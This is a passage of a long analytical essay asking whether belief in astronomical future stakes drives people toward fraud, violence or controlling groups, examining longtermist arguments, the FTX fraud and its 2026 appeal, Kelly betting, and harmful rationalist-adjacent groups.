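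In this account, belief in vast stakes is part of the third trait. If victory will bring a perfect communist society, a Thousand-Year Reich or paradise, any method of winning seems justified. But Althaus and colleagues think the worst cases need all three traits. They imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds his views as probabilities and so might still be argued out of them. They add that without hatred there is no motive for mass harm. They also name instability, competition for power, old grievances and the personalities of leaders as causes.

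The study is useful but can't settle whether belief in high stakes leads to killing. Its authors, who say they aren't historians, decided for themselves which killers were ideological fanatics, and the count of eight in ten depends partly on their choice to list the Second World War as three separate events. One commenter objected that the Mongols killed huge numbers of people simply to build an empire, and that ideology often accompanies wars that would have happened anyway. More importantly, a list of atrocities leaves out every movement that believed in vast stakes and hurt nobody, and we need to know how many of those there were.

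### Billions of people already believe in infinite stakes

Many Christians and Muslims believe that some people will enjoy heaven forever and others will suffer in hell, which makes the stakes infinite. Althaus and colleagues roughly estimate that 200 to 250 million Christians (8% to 10%) and around 400 million Muslims (20%) could be classed as ideological fanatics. Even on these figures, the large majority of both groups are not fanatics. The estimates rely mostly on survey answers about violence or harsh religious laws, and far fewer people ever commit violence. Jehovah's Witnesses, who expect God to destroy the present world soon, are known for refusing to fight in wars.

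The most murderous movements have not made the largest promises either. The Nazis' Thousand-Year Reich was tiny compared with eternity, or even with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. In *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment*, the philosopher Paul Katsafanas treats commitment to a "sacred value", one that a community regards as infinitely important, as only one mark of the political fanatic. Another is identifying with a group that shares the commitment. Belief in enormous stakes is therefore common among both violent and peaceful people, and is a poor guide to who will become violent.

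This is less reassuring about longtermists than it looks. In most religions the infinite reward depends on how the believer behaves, and murder can forfeit it, so a larger reward strengthens the rule against killing. In the astronomical-stakes argument, the reward depends on whether humanity survives, by whatever means, so a larger reward is a stronger reason to break the rule when killing would help. Revolutionaries are a closer parallel, because they also expected the right actions now to lead to a better world. They were usually also certain and full of hatred, whereas most longtermists think in probabilities and care about strangers. But a person can become certain and acquire enemies later. The study acknowledges in a footnote that effective altruism "may even run the risk of becoming fanatical itself".

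### Can a rule hold against 10²⁴ lives?

The usual defence is that longtermists accept side constraints. Greaves and MacAskill exclude cases that involve a serious one, and in a footnote they consider whether their view would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-run effects. They say it would not, because rules against such serious harm are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

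The second reason fails for someone who takes the numbers literally. Suppose a violent plan would cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁵ and a peaceful one would achieve 99.9% as much. With 10²⁴ lives to come, the 0.1% difference is worth 10¹⁶ lives, over a million times the number of people now alive. A peaceful plan with similar benefits would not be enough for this person, so the case against violence rests almost entirely on the first reason.

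The rule also has to be very firm. Most people who believe in side constraints are what philosophers call moderate deontologists. They think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save five others, but perhaps not to save a million. With 10²⁴ future lives, cutting risk by 10⁻¹⁸ has an expected value of a million lives, so this exception would allow a killing for the sake of a change that nobody could detect. Chappell's *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* notes that moderate deontology already lets high enough stakes override the most serious constraints, while Greaves and MacAskill's principle is modest enough to be compatible with absolute ones. That is right about the principle, but the problem remains for anyone who holds the moderate view and also believes the numbers.

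One way to avoid this is to deny that tiny benefits to vast numbers of people add up to a strong reason to act. A commenter on Chappell's post attributes a similar objection to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, that the total may correctly measure how good an outcome is but may still provide only a weak reason to act, which a constraint could outweigh. Heikkinen argues that views which limit such adding up conflict with strong longtermism in general. Limiting it protects people from being killed for the future, but may also remove the duty to put the future first. Greaves and MacAskill think this approach excuses too much, because a Briton in the Second World War could have refused to fight on the grounds that his service made hardly any difference to any one person. They concede one difference, that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

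Simplified versions of the argument sometimes drop the constraint against harming people. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, criticizes a version of Greaves and MacAskill's principle on which high stakes make constraints "insignificant in comparison". In a popular version, Greaves and colleagues give a different rule, that we must do what has the best effects when those effects are much better than the alternatives and the personal sacrifice is small. Their example is saving a child from drowning in a shallow pond, which doesn't require hurting anyone. Read literally, though, the rule has no exception for harming others. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the academic paper keeps the constraint. Greaves and colleagues surely didn't mean to drop it, but someone who read only the popular version wouldn't know about it.

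Moral uncertainty is another possible safeguard. Someone who isn't sure that only outcomes matter should give some weight to the view that killing is forbidden. How much this helps depends on how she combines the views. Suppose she is 99% confident in a theory on which a particular murder is as bad as losing 1,000 lives, and gives 1% to a theory on which it does as much good as saving a million. If she weights each figure by her confidence in the theory, the expected harm is 990 lives and the expected benefit is 10,000, so she would favor the murder because of a theory she thinks is almost certainly false. Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament instead, in which each theory has seats in proportion to its credibility, so that a theory with 1% of the seats can't outvote the rest, however high the stakes are on that theory.

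### A reasoner who knows she makes mistakes

Yudkowsky responds to the charge by accepting the arithmetic but distrusting the person who does it. In posts from 2008, he argues that humans evolved to sincerely believe they should break the rules for the good of the tribe, often when doing so really served their own interests. So he thinks someone convinced that she must kill or deceive innocent people to save the world has probably made a mistake. He recommends "ethical injunctions", rules that people follow even when they calculate that they should break them.

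The logic is the same as for a medical test for a rare disease. Suppose people consider killing for the greater good on 10,000 occasions, and it really would be best on only one. If they always recognise that one, and wrongly approve of killing in 1% of the others, they will approve about 101 killings, of which 100 are mistakes.

A committed longtermist might answer that even a 1% chance of being right is enough when 10²⁴ lives are at stake. But a mistaken killing could raise the risk of extinction by discrediting everyone who works on the danger, or by pushing companies and governments into secrecy. If the one justified killing lowers the risk by one in a million, and each of the 100 mistaken killings raises it by a tenth as much, together they raise it by nine in a million. The size of the future doesn't change that result, because it multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

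So a person can accept astronomical stakes and still have good reason to obey ordinary rules. The weak point is the estimate of the damage a mistaken killing does. If it did less than a hundredth as much long-run harm as a justified killing did good, the same calculation would favor killing, and someone who wants to act can easily persuade herself that it does. She may also think that her error rate is lower than other people's. This is why Yudkowsky wants a rule that people don't recalculate each time. But she would then have to follow the rule even when the calculation behind it favored breaking it, and a strict maximizer will find that hard to accept.

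### When one person can act for everyone

Error rates matter even more when several people could each take the same step alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 scientists each know how to make a dangerous virus and are each deciding whether to publish the method as a warning. Publishing would in fact do more harm than good. Each scientist has only a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, and they judge independently. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

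1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

| People able to act alone | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 100 | 99.997% |

Nobody in this example is reckless or selfish, but the outcome depends on whoever is the most optimistic, much as the optimizer's curse favors whichever project has the most inflated estimate. If the 20 scientists voted and published only if a majority agreed, the chance of a mistake would be below one in a million. Real groups would do much worse, because friends who read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes.

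A person who thinks she should act alone can guard against error by asking why others with the same information and power haven't acted. Believing that the stakes are astronomical should make her more careful about this, since a mistake would do more harm. But it may make her less careful if she thinks the others are cowards or haven't understood the numbers.

### Where the restraint comes from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* in September 2022. FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, collapsed two months later. Karnofsky argued that maximising something is dangerous unless you are sure it is the right thing to maximise, and that effective altruists are trying to maximise something they can't define or measure. A person who wants as much as possible of one thing will give up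 any amount of honesty or loyalty for slightly more of it, so a small mistake about the goal can do a lot of damage.

He thought effective altruists mostly avoided such trouble because they had good judgement and disliked radicalism, and that the ideas offered too little guidance. He wanted them to keep adding pluralism and moderation, which he compared to swimming against a current. After FTX failed, he wrote that he would change little in the piece except the section on avoiding the pitfalls, which he would make less reassuring.

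This seems right about side constraints, which Greaves and MacAskill add as a condition and don't derive from the size of the future. It is less true of the arguments from error. Anyone who does the expected-value calculation honestly has to include the chance that she is wrong and the harm that would follow, which gives her reasons to follow rules and consult others before she acts. But the usual presentation of the argument doesn't prompt her to include these, so someone who remembers only the figure of 10²⁴ has learned the part that weakens restraint and has to find the reasons for restraint elsewhere.

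### What too much caution would cost

Requiring all 20 scientists to agree before anyone publishes creates the opposite risk. If publishing would do more good than harm, and each scientist has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, there is an 88% chance that at least one will block it. A rule that nobody may act without everyone's consent would silence most whistleblowers. An employee who finds that her company has hidden the results of a safety test shouldn't need her colleagues' permission to tell a regulator.

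Absolute rules have drawbacks as well. Greaves and MacAskill mention Kant's notorious view that it is wrong to lie even when a friend's life depends on it. A government that could never harm an innocent person couldn't have fought Nazi Germany. Someone who believes that humanity is in danger could probably accept firm rules and still be useful if the rules were few and covered only acts such as killing, fraud and theft. She would be free to protest, lobby, do research, give money away and report crimes. In the example of the 10,000 occasions, a person who never kills misses one case in which killing would have been best but avoids a hundred mistaken killings.

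## Did belief in astronomical stakes cause the FTX fraud?

Sam Bankman-Fried committed fraud and theft on an enormous scale after telling interviewers for years that he made decisions by expected value. He was the largest source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in April 2022. His case is therefore the standard example for people who think arguments about astronomical stakes do damage.

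### The fraud and the court rulings

In 2017 Bankman-Fried co-founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Two years later he started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade. FTX told customers that their deposits were safe, but he moved billions of dollars of their money to Alameda and spent it on property, political donations and investments. When Alameda had to repay its lenders in June 2022, it borrowed more from FTX to do so. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits that November, and FTX couldn't pay them.

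A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing that FTX had always had enough assets and that the jury should have heard more about why he expected his investments to pay off. Some did, and FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic gained so much value that it helped to repay customers. But on 12 June 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, upheld the conviction. Molly White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that the court relied partly on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that lying to obtain someone's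 money is fraud even if the liar doesn't intend the victim to lose any. The judges held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he sent their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted by ABC News in *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court on 10 September to hear the case, and the government's response was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He has also applied for a presidential pardon.

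The courts had to decide whether Sam Bankman-Fried lied to get other people's money, but not which ideas led him to do it. The evidence about those ideas comes mostly from him and his colleagues.

### What he said about risk

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he was "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", meaning one in the tradition of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and he said yes (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

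Bankman-Fried first objected that a second Earth might not double the world's value if people from this one would eventually have settled it anyway. When Cowen asked him to set that aside, he accepted the game as a pure hypothetical. Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to "nonexistence", as in the St Petersburg game. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) reproduces the exchange.

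Bankman-Fried applied the same reasoning to money in the 80,000 Hours interview. The organisation's summary said that someone offered either $1 million to keep or a 10% chance of $15 million should take the sure million, because losing it would hurt far more than the extra money would help. But someone offered either $1 billion to give away or a 10% chance of $15 billion should gamble, because the expected donation is $1.5 billion. The summary called this approach "totally rational". In November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note saying it no longer endorsed Bankman-Fried as a positive example.

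In a talk to effective altruists at Stanford, Sam Bankman-Fried told students who planned to get rich and give the money away that they almost certainly weren't ambitious enough if they thought their chance of success was above 30%. He said the median amount they ended up donating should probably be close to zero. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, a post written soon after FTX collapsed, quotes the talk at length.

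Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried, pleaded guilty and testified against him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Kaplan cited her recollection of Bankman-Fried saying he would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world twice as good. She also testified that he rejected attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism and thought the only moral rule that mattered was to maximise utility. She said working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal.

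Ellison's testimony about rules is stronger evidence than the coin or Cowen's game, because those were hypothetical questions and people give odd answers to such questions. She was describing a change in her own conduct after years around a belief, which is close to the before-and-after evidence that most discussions of this subject lack. But she was a cooperating witness hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame her boss's philosophy. The belief she described was also utilitarianism without side constraints, which can excuse theft whether the future holds ten billion people or 10²⁴.

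### Working the bet

Each round of Cowen's game multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After n rounds, the expected value is 1.02ⁿ times its starting value, and the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Size if it is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
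| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

Ten rounds raise the expected value by 22% and almost certainly destroy the world. A risk-neutral player should still accept the eleventh round, and every round after it, because each adds another 2%. She therefore never has a reason to stop, but a player who never stops is sure to lose everything eventually. A plan to play forever has an expected value of zero, so by the same rule she should reject the plan, even though she should accept every round in it.

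Ellison's coin is a slightly worse bet than Cowen's game. If heads exactly doubles the world's value and tails destroys it, flipping a fair coin has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as leaving the world alone. A risk-neutral person would therefore prefer to flip only if heads made the world more than twice as good.

Investors and gamblers have a well-known alternative in the Kelly rule, named after John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs. It tells them to stake the fraction of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth. If a bet pays even odds, p is the chance of winning and f is the fraction staked, the average growth rate per round is:

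p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. If p is her chance of winning, she does this by staking the fraction f = p − (1 − p) of her money, which for Cowen's odds is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, or 2% each time. Even if she loses ten rounds in a row, she keeps 82% of her money, but she would typically need about 3,500 rounds to double it. If she stakes more than about 4%, her wealth will tend to shrink in the long run, even though every bet is in her favor. If she stakes everything, one loss leaves her with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Cowen's game requires her to stake everything, so a Kelly bettor would refuse to play.

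In a Twitter thread in December 2020, Bankman-Fried publicly rejected the Kelly rule for sizing bets. His example was a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. With $100,000, the Kelly rule suggests staking about $10,000, but he said he would probably stake about $50,000 because his utility was closer to linear. There is a 35% chance of losing this bet ten times in a row. After that, the Kelly bettor would have about $35,000 left, while someone who staked half of their remaining money each time would have about $100. A strictly risk-neutral person would stake the full $100,000, so Bankman-Fried did not fully follow the principle he was defending.

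In *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, the investment managers Haghani and White (2022) think Sam Bankman-Fried's near-zero risk aversion may explain his story better than anything else. They write that they had never met anyone who came close to zero risk aversion in important financial decisions, and that such a person will almost surely go bust, quite quickly if they understand financial markets. They add that none of this justifies misusing clients' money. Their argument explains why Alameda might have failed, but it doesn't explain the fraud, since investment firms often fail without stealing from anyone.

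### Can a donor take more risk than an investor?

The case for risky philanthropy is partly right. A second million dollars does less for its owner than the first, but a second million dollars' worth of malaria nets can protect about as many people as the first. Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that fighting a single tropical disease could absorb a billion dollars a year, and guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses. He also pointed out that even under the Kelly rule for sizing bets, someone who adds a few million to a pool of trillions should be nearly risk neutral.

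The argument works only if the donor provides a small part of a cause's total funding. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of that total does the same amount of good. The table compares the two options from the 80,000 Hours summary, measured in doublings.

| Money from everyone else | $1 billion for sure | 10% chance of $15 billion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.00 | 0.40 | Sure thing |
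| $10 billion | 0.138 | 0.132 | Sure thing, barely |
| $100 billion | 0.014 | 0.020 | Gamble |
| $1 trillion | 0.0014 | 0.0021 | Gamble |

On this assumption, the gamble becomes the better choice when everyone else gives more than about $11.5 billion to a cause. A donor to global health, where governments and foundations spend far more than that, could reasonably take the gamble, but a donor to a small field such as AI safety should take the sure billion. Bankman-Fried was becoming one of the largest funders of small fields, so his argument for risk neutrality was weakest for the causes he was best known for supporting.

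Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview and suggested in it that altruists should want to be more or less risk-neutral, made a similar point after the collapse. He wrote that returns diminish faster in niche areas like longtermism, that he would lean towards the sure billion, and that he regretted having simplified the matter. Some effective altruists disagreed because they thought a large enough funder could always find large projects.

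The table also assumes that the worst a donor can do is give nothing. FTX's failure was worse than that, because charities had made plans around grants that never arrived and the scandal damaged the reputation of every cause Bankman-Fried had supported. A donor who allows for such losses will take less risk than the table suggests.

### What the size of the future changes

Multiplying every figure in the table by 10²⁴ future lives would not change any of the choices. If the first billion dollars does more good than the second, it still does so when both are worth a trillion times as much. How much financial risk a donor should take depends on how quickly returns diminish, which depends on the number of good projects that need money. Belief in astronomical stakes should therefore have made Bankman-Fried more careful with his fortune, since there were fewer longtermist projects than global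 health projects.

Belief in astronomical stakes should also have made Bankman-Fried wary of Tyler Cowen's game, in which each round has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bostrom would accept ten million years of delay to cut existential risk by one percentage point, and each round adds 49 points. A longtermist could accept the bet only if the second Earth came with a future as vast as ours, so Bankman-Fried was right to raise the caveat that we might have settled the other planet anyway. He was still willing to play because he was risk-neutral, and longtermists usually advise against bets like this.

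The size of the future matters much more when someone decides how much weight to give the victims. Suppose a trader takes $8 billion of customers' deposits and bets it at even odds with a 51% chance of winning. If he wins, he returns the deposits and donates the $8 billion profit. If he loses, the customers lose everything.

Expected donation: 0.51 × $8 billion = $4.08 billion

Expected loss to customers: 0.49 × $8 billion = $3.92 billion

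If a dollar does as much good with a customer as with a charity, the bet is barely worth making, and if it does 5% more good with the customer, the bet does harm. But many effective altruists think a dollar given to the best charities does perhaps a hundred times more good than a dollar spent in a rich country. Someone who counts 10²⁴ future lives could put the ratio at a trillion, which would make the customers' losses almost irrelevant to the calculation.

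On those figures, though, the trader would do more good by stealing the $8 billion and donating it directly than by betting it. The theft is justified only if he is willing to take other people's money whenever doing so produces more good overall. Karnofsky had warned about this danger of maximising. A side constraint against stealing rules out the theft whatever the odds. Even without one, an honest calculation has to include the chance of getting caught and the damage to the cause, which in this case was severe.

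An appetite for risk can explain the size of Sam Bankman-Fried's bets, but not why he hid them. A risk-neutral philanthropist could have asked customers to let him gamble with their deposits in return for a share of the winnings. FTX instead promised customers that it would not gamble with their deposits, presumably because few would have agreed to let it.

*SBF, extreme risk-taking* makes much the same distinction. It concludes that effective altruist ideas were a catalyst for Bankman-Fried's risk-taking, though his personality probably accounts for a lot of it. It also argues that the movement gives people less incentive to deceive than most groups do. Its best criticism is that the movement talked mainly about losses to the person taking the risk. 80,000 Hours' article on ambition advised readers to limit their downsides, but the backup plans it described were for the risk-taker, and it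 said little about customers, employees or charities that might come to depend on that person.

### Judge Kaplan's explanation

At the sentencing, the defence lawyer Marc Mukasey said that Sam Bankman-Fried made decisions with "math in his head", not malice. The prosecutor Nicolas Roos answered that Bankman-Fried would commit the same crime again if he thought the mathematics justified it. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, agreed with Roos. *It haunts me every day* (Axios, 2024) reports that Kaplan returned to Ellison's story about the coin and called that way of thinking a "leitmotif" of his judgement of the whole case. *Even in his final hour, Sam Bankman-Fried insisted FTX was a crisis* (Rowe, 2024) reports that Kaplan saw a more than trivial risk that Bankman-Fried would do "something very bad in the future".

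Kaplan did not think that concern for humanity had led Bankman-Fried to commit fraud. "The goal was power and influence," he said (The Nation, *Sam Bankman-Fried's Hallucinations of Grandeur*). He said that since his days at Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked before Alameda, Bankman-Fried had weighed what he stood to gain against the consequences of getting caught, discounted by their probability. In Kaplan's view, Bankman-Fried knew his conduct was criminal and regretted only "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught" (Axios, *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*, 2024).

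Any embezzler might do that expected-value calculation, in which the value is his own gain. Kaplan had watched weeks of evidence, including testimony from Bankman-Fried that he judged to be perjury, so his opinion of Bankman-Fried's motives deserves weight. But Kaplan was deciding how long to imprison him, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether a noble or a selfish goal had made him dangerous.

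The facts Kaplan relied on can also be read in more than one way. Bankman-Fried spent over $93 million on political donations and once gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president. That looks like vanity, but he also told Cowen that lobbying Washington to prepare for pandemics could turn a dollar into much more than a dollar, and someone who believed that would want political influence too. People often want power both for themselves and for a cause, and they may not know which reason is stronger.

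### Cause or excuse?

Another possibility is that Bankman-Fried used the philosophy to justify what he already wanted to do. After the collapse, he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that his public support for regulation had been "just PR", and agreed that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. He also kept a private list of "random probably bad ideas" for rescuing his reputation, including blaming the collapse on an improbable crash. White, in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*, takes this as a reason to doubt his later claim that FTX had only been temporarily short of cash.

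Bankman-Fried didn't invent his beliefs after he was caught. In the Cowen interview, he agreed that he had been arguing with his mother about trolley problems at 14, and he posted his Twitter thread on the Kelly rule nearly two years before FTX collapsed. The thread doesn't show that his views on risk came before the fraud, because prosecutors dated the fraud back to 2019. He may have sincerely held those views and also found them convenient.

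Bankman-Fried was drawn to utilitarianism before he had heard of effective altruism, which points to a selection effect, since the movement can't have given him that outlook. It did give him a reason to become very rich. He told 80,000 Hours that he had started FTX although Alameda was already successful, because there was no reason to stop at doing well. Without such beliefs he might never have run an exchange and had customer deposits to steal. The beliefs are therefore part of the history of the fraud, but plenty of people found financial companies for the sake of some larger goal and don't steal from their customers.

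The record therefore supports a limited version of the charge. Risk-neutral utilitarianism probably made reckless bets feel like a duty, and if Ellison's testimony is accurate, it also weakened the rules that should have stopped the theft. Astronomical numbers appear much less in the record. When Bankman-Fried explained his appetite for risk, he talked about tropical diseases and the size of government budgets, and his argument would have been the same if humanity had only a century left.

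### An ordinary fraud in a company without controls

Much of what happened at FTX can be explained without philosophy. Several cryptocurrency businesses collapsed in 2022, and the founders of two of them, Alex Mashinsky of the lender Celsius and Do Kwon of Terraform, later pleaded guilty to fraud. Neither was known for worrying about the far future. Bankman-Fried seems more comparable to founders who handle other people's money with little supervision during a price crash than to philosophers, and some of those founders commit fraud whatever they believe.

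The decisive choice, in June 2022, also looks like ordinary embezzlement. When its lenders wanted their money back, Alameda could have admitted that it was in trouble. Instead it took more of the customers' money, which let it keep hoping that prices would recover. Many embezzlers start by covering a loss that they expect to win back. People who are normally cautious often gamble to avoid a certain loss, so this choice isn't good evidence of risk neutrality.

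Almost nobody at FTX was in a position to stop Sam Bankman-Fried. John J. Ray III, who took over the bankrupt company and had earlier overseen the liquidation of Enron, told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. An independent board or a finance chief with access to the bank accounts could have prevented the fraud, even if everyone's views on utilitarianism had stayed the same.

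The beliefs may have mattered indirectly, through the choice of staff. Several members of the inner circle were effective altruists as well as friends, and people who share a mission tend to trust one another and skip checks. Ellison and two other senior colleagues, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has a broader theory that pressure within such groups pushes members towards extremes.

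### People who believed the same things

Thousands of people accepted the same arguments about expected value and the far future, and some of them went into finance to earn money for charity. Very few of these believers are known to have stolen anything. The beliefs are therefore not enough on their own to produce a fraud, but they could still make one more likely. A single famous case isn't enough to show whether fraud is unusually common or rare among believers.

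The fraud rate among all believers may make the group look too good, because most of them never have the chance to steal billions. Only a handful have controlled fortunes that large, and one of them committed fraud. A critic could reasonably find this alarming, although a sample this small can't give a reliable rate.

The most informative comparison is between the group of early Alameda staff who left in 2018 and those who stayed. Many of those who left were effective altruists, including the co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, who later said they had left partly over concerns about risk management and business ethics. They had joined for much the same reasons as those who stayed, and their beliefs didn't prevent them from seeing the danger or acting on it. Their departure may also have made the firm more dangerous, since the colleagues most willing to challenge Bankman-Fried had gone before FTX existed.

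## Do these beliefs lead people into violence or controlling groups?

The rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism, formed around the Sequences, Yudkowsky's online essays about how to think clearly. Many of its members expect AI to wipe out humanity unless somebody prevents it. Some of the small groups that grew out of the community have harmed people more directly than FTX did. If belief in enormous stakes makes people violent or easy to control, we should see signs of it in this community.

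### Three groups and what they believed

Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected with small groups that held very strange beliefs for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen such groups in the community. Some seem to have done no harm, but three did.

| Group | Central belief | What happened |
|---|---|---|
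| The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists named after the blogger Ziz | An obscure version of decision theory, on which people should always escalate when someone threatens them | Six violent deaths linked to the group |
| Leverage Research, an independent research organisation | A grand theory of psychology, and later demons and magic | Abusive therapy-like sessions, panic attacks, and factions that fought each other with occult rituals |
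| Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill | Everyone is selfish and constantly deceives themselves and others | Reports of sexual and drug-related coercion, and a lasting loss of trust in other people |

Academics who study abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as excuses and look for the real causes in threats, sleep deprivation and manipulation. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs were the main problem in their groups. However, none of the beliefs in the table is about the size of the future.

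Brennan attributes the Zizians' stabbing of their landlord and a shootout with police to their decision theory. The idea resembles deterrence, in that always fighting back can protect a person because nobody gains by threatening them. But this works only if the other side knows it and gives way, which police officers generally don't. Members had argued for the theory for years before anyone became violent. Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the main witness against several Zizians, seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog.

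At Leverage, researchers charted how a person's goals and beliefs were connected, and had people report what they "really" believed. Someone who reported during a moment of irritation that she didn't love her partner might end up leaving him. Some researchers began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and later took the metaphor literally. People there had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic even to decide whose turn it was to buy groceries.

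### Where the stakes came in

Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they notice what a belief implies and act on it. This has sometimes served them well, and Brennan credits them with better views than many others about masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But most people are protected from bad theories because they never act on them, and this habit removes that protection. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists distrust the usual experts, and that some then reason badly on their own or defer to a less conventional authority.

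Believing that the stakes were enormous made this worse. One interviewee who knew the Zizians said that every action took on great meaning. Trivial things seemed huge, while a gunfight with police seemed no more extraordinary than an argument about who had washed the dishes. Other people believed that AI would kill everyone but lacked the skills to help prevent it. They joined whichever project would take them, or spent hours in tense conversations trying to cure the depression or procrastination that kept them from being useful.

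Black Lotus is an example of how a manipulator can use this logic. Dill convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that was true, almost any amount of time and money they spent on improving his mood was worthwhile. The argument has the same structure as Pascal's mugging, because the size of the reward rested on Dill's word and his followers gave their time and money before receiving it.

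Isolation kept such ideas from being challenged. Leverage's researchers lived, worked and dated together, and their research groups kept secrets from one another, so the healthier groups couldn't restrain the others. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask several others for their opinion and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.

Having an outside measure of success also mattered. The Leverage groups that worked on practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, functioned better than those that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. A group can test whether its program runs, but it has no such test for its theory of a colleague's hidden motives.

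The most useful comparison in Brennan's article is with Benton House, an early rationalist group house. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, and used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the whole future depended on it. He learned to program, became happier, and now gives money to AI safety and global health charities. He was as vulnerable as many members of the harmful groups and believed in the same stakes. His story and the contrast within Leverage suggest that the belief alone isn't enough to cause the harm, although steadier people may also have chosen the more practical projects.

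Brennan's interviewees include Brennan's own former partners and friends, so they were unusually candid but are far from a random sample. There are no former Zizians to interview, so Brennan calls any account of that group's inner life speculative. People who have left a harmful group may also prefer to blame an idea rather than a person for misleading them. One interviewee doubted that rationalists are more dysfunctional than other people and thought their troubles just make better stories.

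### Ideas, or the wish to belong?

Oliver Habryka proposed a different explanation in 2023 for the Zizians, Leverage and FTX. He thinks that what drives most people to extremes is the desire to fit in, which is also what makes most people conventional. In his account, a group goes wrong in steps:

1. An ordinary group forms around a demanding standard, such as helping as many people as possible.
2. Members win respect by showing that they live up to it.
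3. Insecure members, or members who are competing for scarce money or jobs, make larger and larger sacrifices to prove their devotion.
4. People who dislike this leave. The remaining members are more committed on average, so the standard rises and the competition starts again.

Habryka calls the departure of moderates evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. Members judge their conduct by what they think the others expect, so a group can drift towards conduct that hardly any of them would defend in private. He guesses that about 90% of people could be pushed into extreme beliefs or violence under the right pressure. He argues that we rarely see this because groups that go to extremes tend to destroy themselves. The religions that have lasted for centuries are mostly moderate, but a new movement hasn't been through that selection.

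He gave the theory no more than even odds, though it was still his leading guess. It fits FTX quite well, since the cautious staff left Alameda in 2018 and those who remained faced less opposition. Some of his readers thought the opposite was true, because in their experience members who mostly want company stay sensible, and the danger comes from people who follow an idea to its conclusion whatever their friends think.

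The two accounts lead to different expectations.

| | If beliefs do most of the work | If the wish to belong does |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes furthest | The members most convinced by the argument | The most insecure members |
| People outside any group | Some act on the idea alone | Very few do |
| Before the harm | The argument for it appears long in advance | Moderates leave and demands on members rise |
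| After someone leaves | The belief lasts until someone refutes it | The belief fades in new company |

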